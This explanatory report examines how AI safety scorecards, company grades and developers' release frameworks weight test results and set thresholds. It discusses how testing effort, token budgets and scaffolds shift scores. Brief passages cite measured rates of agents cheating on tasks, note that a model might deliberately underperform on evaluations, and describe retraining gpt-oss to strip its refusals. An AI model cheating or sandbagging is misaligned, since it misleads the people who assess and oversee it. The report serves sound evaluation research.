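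Version 5 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index averages nine evaluations in four categories, each weighted 25%: knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. For this version, Artificial Analysis added two tests, upgraded three and removed three. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, and the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46.

| Test | Status in version 5 | Weight | Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Contribution to the gap |
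|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | New | 15% | 59 | 34 | 3.75 |
| HLE-Diamond | Upgraded | 10% | 68 | 37 | 3.1 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | New | 15% | 46 | 28 or less | 2.7 or more |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | Upgraded | 10% | 61 | 45 | 1.6 |
| The five other tests | One upgraded, four kept | 50% | | | about 0.9 or less |
| Total | | 100% | 58 | 46 | 12 |

Four new or upgraded tests account for at least 11 of the 12 points between the two models, although they make up only half the index's weight. The two models score nearly the same on the other half, and Kimi beat every other model on one of those tests, Terminal-Bench 4.0.

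This suggests that the new tests matter more than the exact weights. If all nine evaluations had equal weight, the four tests' combined weight would fall from 50% to 44%, and they would still contribute at least 10 points to the gap. To bring the gap back to 3 points by changing only the weights, Artificial Analysis would have to cut the four tests' combined weight to roughly a tenth. We can't separate the two effects exactly because the announcement doesn't give the previous version's weights or both models' scores on the dropped tests.

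Removing easy questions from a test can act like a change of scale. When Artificial Analysis upgraded CritPt, a test of research-level physics, it dropped 30 of the 70 questions because seven leading models had solved them in every attempt. Opus and Kimi score 16 points apart on the 40 that remain. If both can solve the other 30, they would score about 78% and 69% on the full test, a gap of 9 points. The gap is wider on the shorter test because each question counts for 1.75 times as much. Dropping easy questions makes sense for a ranking, since they no longer separate the leaders, but a release cut-off based on the test would have to fall to match.

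The gap depends even more on the definition of an open model than on the index's weights. Kimi's developer had not yet released the model's parameters when the index came out. The best model that people could already download scored 32, which makes the gap 26 points.

According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, some of the tests also have gates. FrontierCode scores a coding task zero if it fails any blocking check, and AutomationBench scores a task zero if the model violates a guardrail. The index then averages these scores, so a model that breaks the rules on one task can still make up the loss on others.

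### Weighing refusals against helpful answers

Artificial Analysis launched its Safety Index in December 2026. According to *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), the index combines five evaluations, one of which tests whether refusals hold up when a user tries common tricks to get around them. It measures how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones of the same type. The second measure prevents a model that refuses everything from getting the top score. The index combines the two in a weighted mean that favours refusal, on the grounds that the harms it covers are severe and almost universally condemned. It leaves out bias and manipulation, where the right response is a matter of judgement, and data privacy, which depends heavily on context.

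The weight on refusal can decide which model comes first. One of the five evaluations is a version of *FORTRESS*, a test of safeguards against threats to national security and public safety. The original has published scores for four older models. Each model has an average risk score for harmful requests and an over-refusal score for harmless ones. Both run from 0 to 100, and lower is better. Subtracting each score from 100 and averaging the two results roughly imitates the Safety Index.

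| Weight on avoiding harm | o1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek R1 | A model that refuses everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 86.6 | 82.1 | 66.2 | 60.9 | 50 |
| 75% | 82.4 | 84.0 | 49.9 | 41.4 | 75 |
| 90% | 80.0 | 85.1 | 40.2 | 29.7 | 90 |

With equal weights, o1 comes first. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest risk score but refused 21.8% of harmless requests, so it leads only when avoiding harm has more than about 69% of the weight. Above 85%, a model that refused everything would beat all four, which is the problem that counting refusals of harmless requests was meant to solve.

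In a release decision, putting too little weight on refusal lets good answers to harmless questions offset dangerous answers to harmful ones. At a 50% weight, Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 66 despite a risk score of 66.29, because it answered nearly all the harmless requests. Counting helpfulness towards safety may be reasonable for a company choosing a model, which is the use Artificial Analysis has in mind. A developer deciding whether to release a model could avoid the offset by setting a minimum standard for refusals and assessing helpfulness separately. Scale AI's FORTRESS leaderboard ranks models by risk score alone and prints the over-refusal score in brackets.

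A scorecard with several tests can still concentrate its weight on one kind of safety. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks across 192 language models and found that the benchmarks overlap heavily. Three factors explained most of the differences between models: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. Several scorecard rows that mostly measure strictness would therefore give strictness extra weight, as duplicate rows do.

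### Grades for AI companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies instead of models. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, collects evidence on 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts then grade nine companies from A+ to F, though not every expert grades every domain. The institute converts the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averages the experts' grades in each domain. A company's overall score is the average of its six domain scores, weighted equally.

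Each expert decides how much each indicator counts within a domain, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders see only the average grade, not these weights. The number of indicators also varies by domain. Information sharing has ten and existential safety has four, so an average indicator carries 1.7% of the total in the first and 4.2% in the second.

The institute publishes each company's overall score but only letters for the domains. The letters seem to round down, since Anthropic's 2.66 is a C+ (2.3) even though it is much closer to a B− (2.7). An existential safety grade of D+ therefore means a score from 1.3 up to just under 1.7. This is precise enough to recalculate the totals under other weights. If one domain gets half the weight and the other five get a tenth each,

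new total = 0.6 × published total + 0.4 × score in that domain

The ranges below are recalculations from the published grades, not the institute's own figures.

| Company | Published total, equal weights | Current harms at 50% | Existential safety at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.68–2.80 | 2.12–2.28 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2.17–2.29 | 1.89–2.05 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 2.01–2.13 | 1.61–1.73 |
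| Meta | 1.32 | 1.07–1.19 | 0.79–1.07 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 1.21–1.33 | 0.53–0.81 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 1.20–1.32 | 0.52–0.80 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 0.39–0.67 | 0.39–0.67 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0.56–0.68 | 0.28–0.56 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 0.20–0.48 | 0.20–0.48 |

The top three stay in the same order under all three weightings. Anthropic leads five of the six domains, and OpenAI leads only in risk assessment, where both have a C+. With the other five domains weighted equally, OpenAI would rank first only if risk assessment had more than 57% of the weight, even assuming the largest lead there that a shared C+ allows.

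The middle of the ranking is less stable. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud both overtake Meta when current harms has half the weight, and they first do so somewhere between 38% and 49%. Meta has a D− in that domain, partly because of problems with children's safety, while the two Chinese companies have a C−. The two Chinese companies' overall scores are only 0.01 apart, so almost any change in the weights could reverse their order.

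The grades are more sensitive to the weights than the ranking is. OpenAI's score of 2.28 is just below the 2.3 needed for a C+, and moving about two percentage points of weight from existential safety to information sharing would raise it to that grade. The institute calls the score a C+ in one place in its text, but its table gives a C, as does Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

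If the pass mark were a C, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would all pass with equal weights. With half the weight on existential safety, Anthropic would still pass and Google DeepMind would fail, but the published letter grades are not precise enough to show whether OpenAI would pass. The three companies rank in the same order under both weightings.

### A rating of twelve safety frameworks

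In a rating of developers' release frameworks, by contrast, the order of the companies is sensitive to the weights but the verdict is not. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of twelve companies for SaferAI. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria, taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and weighted the criteria by their own judgement of importance. Some criteria count only the better of two ways a company can achieve the same aim. The criteria are grouped into four dimensions, each with a quarter of the total weight. The table shows two pairs of companies with close scores.

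| Company | Risk identification | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk treatment | Risk governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 11% | 20% |

Anthropic's lead depends on governance, which includes who makes decisions and who audits them. If governance had less than about 19% of the weight instead of 25%, with the rest divided equally among the other categories, OpenAI would come first. Google DeepMind would pass Meta if risk treatment, which covers safeguards, had more than 34%.

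With a cut-off of 50%, all twelve companies would fail whatever the weights on the four dimensions, because none scores above 49% on any dimension. Google DeepMind's result would again depend on the weights if the cut-off were 20%, since it would pass with governance weighted at 25% and fail with governance at 28%.

The choice of what to measure seems to matter more than the weights. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, while another rating, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues explain that they assessed only the written commitments in each framework, where Meta's wording was firmer, while other ratings also count factors such as safety research. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators for its own safety frameworks domain but leaves the grading to its experts, who gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C−.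 The companies updated their frameworks between the two assessments, so comparing the results doesn't isolate the graders' influence. SaferAI also helped G42, an Abu Dhabi company, write the framework that came third, so its choices deserve some scrutiny.

### Reporting each hazard separately

Another option is to publish the results without a total. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists 17 benchmarks and 78 reports on individual models, with a separate figure for each hazard. Its results for three models released in November 2026 follow, and lower is better. The first two columns show the chance that a single attempt to get around the safeguards succeeds, and the third shows how often an agent cheated on ordinary tasks.

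| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse | Cheating on tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

Astra is better than Sol on all three hazards, and Sol is better than Neon, so they can be ranked on these results without weights. The separate results also show that Neon's cheating rate is ten times Astra's, which an average could hide.

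Readers can't judge from separate figures alone whether a 2.9% chance of getting around biological safeguards is acceptable, because that depends on how many people will try and what they could do with the answers. They also can't tell whether to prefer a model that cheats more or one that gives away more biological information. Gray Swan ran 16 evaluations on Astra and only eight on Neon, so anyone calculating a total would first have to decide what to do about the missing results.

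## How the testing method moves the scores before any weighting

A weak test can make a dangerous model look safe, and a committee can't correct for that by debating the weights. On the invented scorecard with equal weights, each point on biological misuse is worth a quarter of a point in the composite. If better testing lowered the biology score by 12 points, from 55 to 43, the composite would be exactly 70 and the model would just pass. A 15-point drop would lower the composite to 69.25 and block the release. Some changes in testing method have moved real scores by more than 15 points.

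### Training a model to do its worst

In August 2025 OpenAI was preparing to release gpt-oss, a pair of open models. Attackers could retrain the models to remove their safeguards, so testing only the released versions would have revealed little about the risk. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore trained the larger model to perform as well as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but couldn't build such a model from scratch.

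They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut its refusals to almost zero without making it less capable. For biology, they then trained it to browse the web and find errors in laboratory protocols. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden string of text.

The biology scores rose substantially. On long questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored 0 because it refused to answer, while the retrained version beat the expert baseline of about 20%. It still fell short of experts at finding errors in protocols. The cyber scores barely changed. Most of the gains in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser, but the released model didn't refuse the cyber tasks, and browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time. Three further methods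 added at most four percentage points each. A developer therefore can't correct for weak testing by subtracting the same number of points from every criterion.

The result for refusals also depends on how the developer releases the model. On the invented scorecard, a version without refusal training would answer nearly all the hazardous biology requests and score 0 on that criterion, so it would fail. That result is relevant if attackers can retrain the model, but too pessimistic if they can use it only through the developer's servers. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, reports the refusal rate alongside the severity of the answers a model does give. Severity alone doesn't show how often a model complies.

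Wallace and colleagues also compared the retrained model with others. It did worse on nearly every test than OpenAI's o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below its "High" threshold for dangerous capability. On tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it scored about three to five points higher than the open model DeepSeek R1 with browsing. OpenAI hadn't retrained the rival models, so the extra training could explain that whole lead. Stronger testing would probably have raised the rivals' scores without making gpt-oss any less dangerous in absolute terms. This strengthens OpenAI's conclusion that the release would add little to what attackers already had.

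OpenAI acted on 11 of the 22 recommendations that outside reviewers made about its testing method, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). OpenAI declined to generate several candidate actions and keep the best one in every evaluation, because it expected little further gain. It still describes its cyber results as likely lower bounds.

### Larger computing budgets

Testers usually limit how many tokens, or short pieces of text, a model can process during a task. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, studied the effect of raising this limit in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026). It gave six models far more tokens than usual on five benchmarks. The table shows how much scores rose on average compared with a typical published limit.

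| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
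| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. The small gains on the two software benchmarks are partly due to their high starting budgets. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on those benchmarks by about 25%. HealthBench scores, by contrast, levelled off within 16,000 tokens.

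Cyber test scores are among the most sensitive to the testing method. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the token budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. McFadyen and colleagues analysed results for ten models on 71 cyber puzzles and found that all ten were still improving at 50 million tokens.

AISI also estimates the length of cyber task that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For the best models, this rises from about 2 to 14 hours as the token budget grows from 2.5 million to 50 million. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a low limit cuts off the hardest attacks first.

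Extra computing can also make a model look safer. When OpenAI raised the larger gpt-oss model's reasoning effort from low to high, its HealthBench score rose from 53.0 to 57.6, which would make it look safer on everyday harms. Its score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 5.2% to 14.9%, or to 19.0% with tools, and a similar gain on a weapons test would make it look more dangerous. A developer who tested everyday harms at high effort and misuse at low effort would make the model look safer in both categories. Higher effort doesn't always raise scores, though. On a test of airline customer service, the smaller gpt-oss model scored 42.6% at medium effort and 38.0% at high.

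### More attempts

A model that solves a task in 5% of independent attempts has a 46% chance of solving it at least once in 12 attempts, the number OpenAI allowed in its cyber tests. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75% of them. That many attempts may be practical for an attacker searching public code for flaws, but they would probably attract attention on a live system.

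The gains from repetition vary in practice because attempts at the same task often fail for the same reason. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten short ones using the same total number of tokens, and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. Switching to ten short attempts raised the average score from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 63% to 65% on FrontierMath.

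Letting models resubmit answers to Humanity's Last Exam raised scores by 9.3 points without feedback on whether an answer was right, and by 25.2 points with it. Such feedback is realistic for hacking, since an attacker can see whether an attack has worked, but less realistic for biology, where checking a protocol may take weeks in a laboratory. The right number of attempts and amount of feedback therefore depend on the attacker a test is meant to imitate, and Stelling and colleagues include how well test conditions match that attacker in their ratings of release frameworks.

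### Prompts, tools and scaffolds

Even the wording of a question can affect a model's answer. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes asking the same question in several ways to check that a result reflects the model's knowledge rather than the effect of one phrasing.

For tasks with many steps, testers also choose a scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five models with three scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark of general research tasks. The simplest scaffold let the model alternate between thinking and acting, and the other two made it plan first. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's scores with its best and worst scaffolds differed by 28 percentage points, while GPT-5.5's differed by only 6.

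Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold, but Opus gained more from planning on the harder questions than the two smaller Claude models did. The 28-point gap excludes attempts affected by a software fault, and counting those attempts as wrong answers halves it to 14 points. The simplest scaffold also had a different web tool, so part of the gap may come from the tool rather than from how the scaffolds organised the work.

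METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found almost no effect from replacing its own general-purpose scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI had optimised for their own models. It measured how long a software task each model could handle. When METR repeatedly resampled the results, Claude Code beat the general scaffold for Claude Opus 4.5 in 50.7% of samples, and Codex beat it for GPT-5 in 14.5%. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed the result. METR had already put work into its scaffolds, which may be why the specialised ones added so little.

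The effect of a larger testing budget also depends on the type of task. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) rescored completed runs as if the testers had stopped them at a lower budget. Larger budgets raised success on hacking challenges, though unevenly, and did not meaningfully improve results on a test of investigating attacks. If a scorecard gave a model credit for helping defenders, a larger testing budget could therefore raise the model's measured danger without raising its measured benefit.

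Starace cites a study of 33 scaffolds on eight benchmarks. When the scaffold changed, absolute scores became harder to predict, but the order of the models stayed stable. Changing the scaffold may therefore affect verdicts more than rankings.

### Testing effects compared with weighting effects

The next table applies some of these differences to the invented model. In it, all weights are equal, and one criterion's score drops by one point for each percentage point of extra capability.

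| Change in the test | Measured difference | Composite | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger budget, HealthBench | 0.3 | 72.9 | Release |
| Further cyber methods, gpt-oss | 4 at most | 72.0 or more | Release |
| 50 million tokens instead of 10 million, AISI cyber tasks | about 8 | 71.0 | Release |
| Larger budget, FrontierMath | 11.7 | 70.1 | Release |
| Retrained instead of released gpt-oss, long biology questions | more than 20 | below 68.0 | Do not release |
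| Best instead of worst scaffold, Opus 4.7 on GAIA | 28 | 66.0 | Do not release |

Most of these benchmarks don't measure dangerous capabilities, so the table shows only how large testing effects can be. The effect on a score also depends on the scale. On the cyber scale used earlier, each extra percentage point of success lowers a model's score by two points. If a larger budget raised the invented model's success rate by 8 percentage points, from 19% to 27%, its cyber score would fall by 16 points, which is enough to block the release. However, AISI's 8% is the share of tasks that became solvable, so the average success rate could rise by less.

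Replacing equal weights with the second committee's weights lowered the composite by 6.9 points. A testing error in one equally weighted criterion would have to reach 27.6 points, about the largest gap Starace found, to have the same effect. A 12-point error would move the composite by 3 points, or by 6 if it affected both biology and cyber. For this model, then, the disagreement about weights matters more than a typical testing error in one domain, but only slightly more than the same error in two.

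Weak tests of dangerous capabilities nearly always make a model look safer than it is, whereas people can disagree about weights in either direction. A developer can find out how much a weak test missed by running a stronger one, but no experiment can show how much cyber risk should offset a given biological risk.

Gates don't solve the problem of weak testing either. If the floor for biology is 50, a model that scores 55 on a weak test and 40 on a thorough one passes with the first score and fails with the second, whatever weight biology has in the composite score. Similarly, when every score is above the cut-off, better testing can change the verdict even though changing the weights can't.

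### Uneven testing as a hidden change of weights

The more weight a criterion has, the more an error in its score moves the composite. The next table varies the weight on biology and divides the remaining weight equally among the other three criteria. The last column shows how far the biology score can fall before the model fails.

| Weight on biology | Composite | Largest fall that still allows release |
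|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 76.6 | any fall, even to 0 |
| 0.15 | 75.4 | 36 points |
| 0.20 | 74.2 | 21 points |
| 0.25 | 73.0 | 12 points |
| 0.30 | 71.8 | 6 points |
| 0.35 | 70.6 | 1.7 points |

A higher weight on biology lowers the composite and also makes each missed biology point count for more. Suppose a committee raises the weight on biology from 0.25 to 0.30, and better testing lowers the biology score by 7 points. On its own, the new weight lowers the composite by 1.2 points, and the new score lowers it by 1.75. Adding those two drops would leave the composite at 70.05, just above the cut-off. But when both changes are made, it falls to 69.7, below the cut-off, because the extra weight also applies to the 7 lost points.

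If testers examine one domain less thoroughly than the others, the effect is like reducing its weight. Suppose thorough testing would give the invented model a biology score of 40, but a quick test gives 55. Under the equal weights of 0.25 that the committee agreed on, the quick test produces a composite of 73. With the accurate score, the composite would be 73 only if biology's weight were about 0.15, nearly 40% lower. The equivalent weight would be different for another model, so the committee couldn't fix the problem by permanently raising biology's weight.

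Committees may not notice this because reports often omit how hard the testers tried. McFadyen and colleagues examined 61 published sources of results on the benchmarks they studied. Of these, 69% gave no token limit and 46% didn't state how many answers a model could submit. Effort can also differ between models. Starace notes that, for one paper, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks adapting scaffolds to two models and did less for the other models.

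### Safety margins and "cannot rule out"

A developer that suspects its tests are too weak can subtract a safety margin from the scores. Taking 12 points off each of the biology, cyber and loss-of-control scores would lower the invented model's equal-weight composite from 73 to 64, so it would fail. The same margin would block every model with a composite below 79, even if the tests had already found everything the model could do.

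The margin could instead depend on whether the score is still rising as the budget grows. AISI treats a score that is still rising when the test stops as a lower bound, so that score needs a larger margin than one that has levelled off. But levelling off doesn't prove that a model has reached its limit. McFadyen and colleagues warn that different tools or a different way of using the budget might still raise the score.

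METR used another kind of margin when it evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model. It projected progress aggressively over the next six months and concluded that, if the trend held, further development would pose low risk from the threats it considered. It could not rule out a sudden break in the trend, and it relied partly on OpenAI's statements about capability elicitation. A projection like this could also be too low if it is based on low-budget tests. For models from the past year, AISI found that cyber capability grew about 60% faster when it measured progress at 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million.

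Developers can also treat a model as dangerous when tests are inconclusive, as in OpenAI's "cannot rule out" judgement on Astra. One way for a model to reach the "Critical" level is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. By September, OpenAI was describing Astra as its first model to reach that level, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026).

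This puts the burden of proof on the developer, but caution has drawbacks. OpenAI introduced stricter isolation and encrypted the model's saved copies. It also monitors all of Astra's external tool use for misaligned behaviour, which it says takes significant compute, though uncertainty about cyber tests isn't the only reason for this monitoring. Users can also lose useful functions. Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, blocks tasks in high-risk areas of biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5, with those safeguards lifted, is available only to a small number of trusted partners. Biologists and security researchers outside that group may lose legitimate help.

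"Cannot rule out" also needs a standard of evidence, because no finite test can completely rule out a capability. If any remaining doubt were enough to count a model as dangerous, every model would count, and the tests would no longer affect the decision. Even a generous margin may fail if a model deliberately underperforms. The Frontier Model Forum expects developers to pay increasing attention to capabilities that could undermine the assessments.

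Stronger testing is sometimes cheap compared with these precautions. AISI's cyber runs, limited to 50 million tokens each, cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At the average price, five attempts at each of 71 puzzles would cost about $3,550 per model. Retraining a model as Wallace and colleagues did is far more expensive, and larger token budgets eventually become costly too, because each doubling adds only about the same number of percentage points. A developer with limited funds could first extend the tests whose results are still rising and whose criteria have the most weight, since those are most likely to change the verdict.

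## How AI developers' release frameworks combine their evidence

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI calculates a weighted total when it decides whether to release a model. Their release frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability at which a model needs stronger safeguards, and apply them to each domain separately. In simplified form, a model qualifies for release if, in every domain,

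capability is below the threshold, or safeguards reduce the risk enough.

Under this rule, a good result on cyberattacks can't offset a bad one on biological weapons, but strong safeguards can offset a dangerous capability within the same domain. Developers also have to decide which domains to include, where to set the thresholds, how to interpret conflicting tests and how much remaining risk to accept, and these choices can change a verdict just as weights can.

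### From a scorecard to separate thresholds

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, used a scorecard. OpenAI graded each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in four categories: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. The highest grade became the overall rating. OpenAI could release a model only if its grades after safeguards were medium or lower, and could develop it further only if they were high or lower. GPT-4o, released in 2024, was medium on persuasion and low on everything else, so it was medium overall. Taking the highest grade is the minimum rule with the scale reversed. It needs no weights, but the result depends on which categories are included, since GPT-4o would have been low overall without persuasion.

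The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) leaves out persuasion because OpenAI decided it didn't fit its definition of severe harm. The framework covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, each with a High and a Critical threshold. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level needs them during development too. OpenAI sets thresholds for a capability only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new since about 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy, so a serious danger that nobody yet knows how to measure gets no threshold.

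OpenAI starts with automated tests and sets in advance the score on each that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. It can add expert testing or laboratory studies, and then makes a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision, which the board can reverse.

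OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. It divides cyber, weapons and loss-of-control risks into three tiers each, but has no settled tiers for harmful manipulation. OpenAI may release a model if it judges the risk remaining after safeguards to be "within acceptable levels", based on both the scale and the probability of harm. The document gives no number for what is acceptable.

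Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, has four thresholds. One covers models that could help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, and another covers models that could replace the rare experts needed to make new ones. The other two cover misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and the automation of research. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report that assesses each threat, the overall risk, and whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about releases. Between reports, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis of any significantly more capable model.

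Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025 version) has a similar structure and also has no weighted total. If a model reaches a "critical capability level" for misuse, a company governance body must approve a safety case (a structured argument that the risk is acceptable) before external release.

| Domain | Anthropic's policy | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | OpenAI's Governance Framework | Google DeepMind's framework |
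|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Two thresholds | High and Critical | Three tiers | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | None | High and Critical | Three tiers | Yes |
| Automated AI research | One threshold | High and Critical | Part of loss of control | Yes |
| Misalignment or loss of control | One threshold | Under research | Three tiers, mostly exploratory | Exploratory |
| Manipulation | None | None | No settled tiers | Yes |

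### Choosing the domains and thresholds

In a weighted average, leaving out a domain is the same as giving it a weight of zero. Without everyday harms, the invented model's equal-weight composite falls from 73 to 65.7, and the model fails. Leaving a domain out of a set of gates, by contrast, cannot make release harder, because it removes one way to fail.

Anthropic's policy has four thresholds, but none is specifically for cyberattacks, so hacking ability alone wouldn't trigger any of them. The policy covers the catastrophic risks Anthropic prioritises most, and Anthropic handles other risks elsewhere. For example, it blocks high-risk cyber tasks in the general version of its model and offers the unrestricted version only to selected partners. A reader who looked only at the thresholds would underestimate how much cyber risk affects Anthropic's releases.

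OpenAI's definitions of severe harm also imply a trade-off between casualties and financial damage. The Preparedness Framework covers harms that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If we treat 2,000 casualties and $200 billion in damage as equally bad, one casualty is equivalent to $100 million. The Governance Framework follows the much lower figures in California's SB 53, which imply about $20 million per death. Both definitions set how much financial damage gets the same attention as a given number of casualties, although OpenAI didn't intend either as a price.

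Small changes in wording can substantially change a threshold. Anthropic considers research automated if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and AI is plausibly a substantial cause. Doubling means two years' progress in one. If a normal year's improvement in capabilities were equivalent to a 9-fold increase in training resources, the threshold would be an 81-fold increase in one year. Someone who took "doubles" to mean twice the usual factor would set the threshold at 18-fold and trigger the safeguards much earlier.

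In July, Anthropic also decided that the threshold isn't crossed if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down enough to keep the overall pace steady, because the policy is meant to detect self-reinforcing acceleration. This is a reasonable choice, but someone more worried about dependence on AI researchers could defend the opposite one.

### Counting tests that disagree

When several tests bear on one threshold, the developer needs a rule for combining them. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on the model the company released in September, lists four tests of laboratory knowledge that bear on the High threshold for biology. Astra exceeded the warning score on three, and OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution.

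The count depends on how OpenAI handles refusals. Astra answered 63.3% of questions correctly on a test of practical know-how, below the warning score of 80%. It refused or only partly answered many others, and OpenAI counted all of those as correct, which raised the score to 90%. On a test of errors in published laboratory protocols, even the adjusted score of 45.4% was below the warning score of 54%. OpenAI is considering retiring two of the tests because models may now be too good at them for the results to be informative. Presumably these are two of the three that Astra passed.

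The next table shows what different counting rules would conclude from the same results.

| Threshold and tests counted | Tests above the warning score | One is enough | More than half | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High, refusals counted as correct | 3 of 4 | Reached | Reached | Not reached |
| High, refusals counted as wrong | 2 of 4 at most | Reached | Not reached | Not reached |
| High, without the two tests OpenAI may retire | 1 of 2 | Reached | Not reached | Not reached |
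| Critical | 0 of 4 | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached |

OpenAI doesn't state how it counts refusals, and the High verdict depends on that choice. Counting them all as wrong would almost certainly understate what Astra knows, while counting them all as correct gives an upper bound, so the true score lies between the first two rows. The Critical verdict is the same under every counting rule, much as a model's verdict doesn't depend on the weights when all its scores are on one side of the cut-off.

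The Critical verdict depends on which tests OpenAI chose. OpenAI had used three tests of biological design, but it retired two of them and added three that it considers more relevant to the threat. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the new set is harder to pass, though they can compare its results with those of the retired tests, which OpenAI published one last time.

### Setting the remaining risk against benefits and rivals

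Anthropic's policy includes benefits directly in the decision by requiring each Risk Report to explain whether they justify the identified risks. It doesn't specify how to measure benefits or how much risk a given benefit can offset. Two executives could therefore agree on every test result and still disagree about whether faster medical research justifies a slightly higher chance of catastrophe.

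Other companies' behaviour can also change the standard. Anthropic previously committed to keeping its models' risks at an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It dropped that commitment in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic now commits to delaying until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained if it is clearly ahead with a model that can automate AI research, but makes no such commitment if it has close rivals with weak safeguards. The same model with the same test results could therefore be held back or released depending on Anthropic's competitors.

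When a comparison with rivals plays a major role in a decision to proceed, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the Risk Report. This requirement adds a check on the use of such comparisons but doesn't limit how much risk they can justify.

OpenAI may lower its required safeguards if a rival releases a model with High or Critical capabilities and weaker protections. It must first rigorously confirm that the rival has done so and judge that lowering its own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. If every developer followed this last condition, they couldn't keep lowering their safeguards in response to each other, because none could go below another. But a single developer that ignored it could lower the standard for all the rest.

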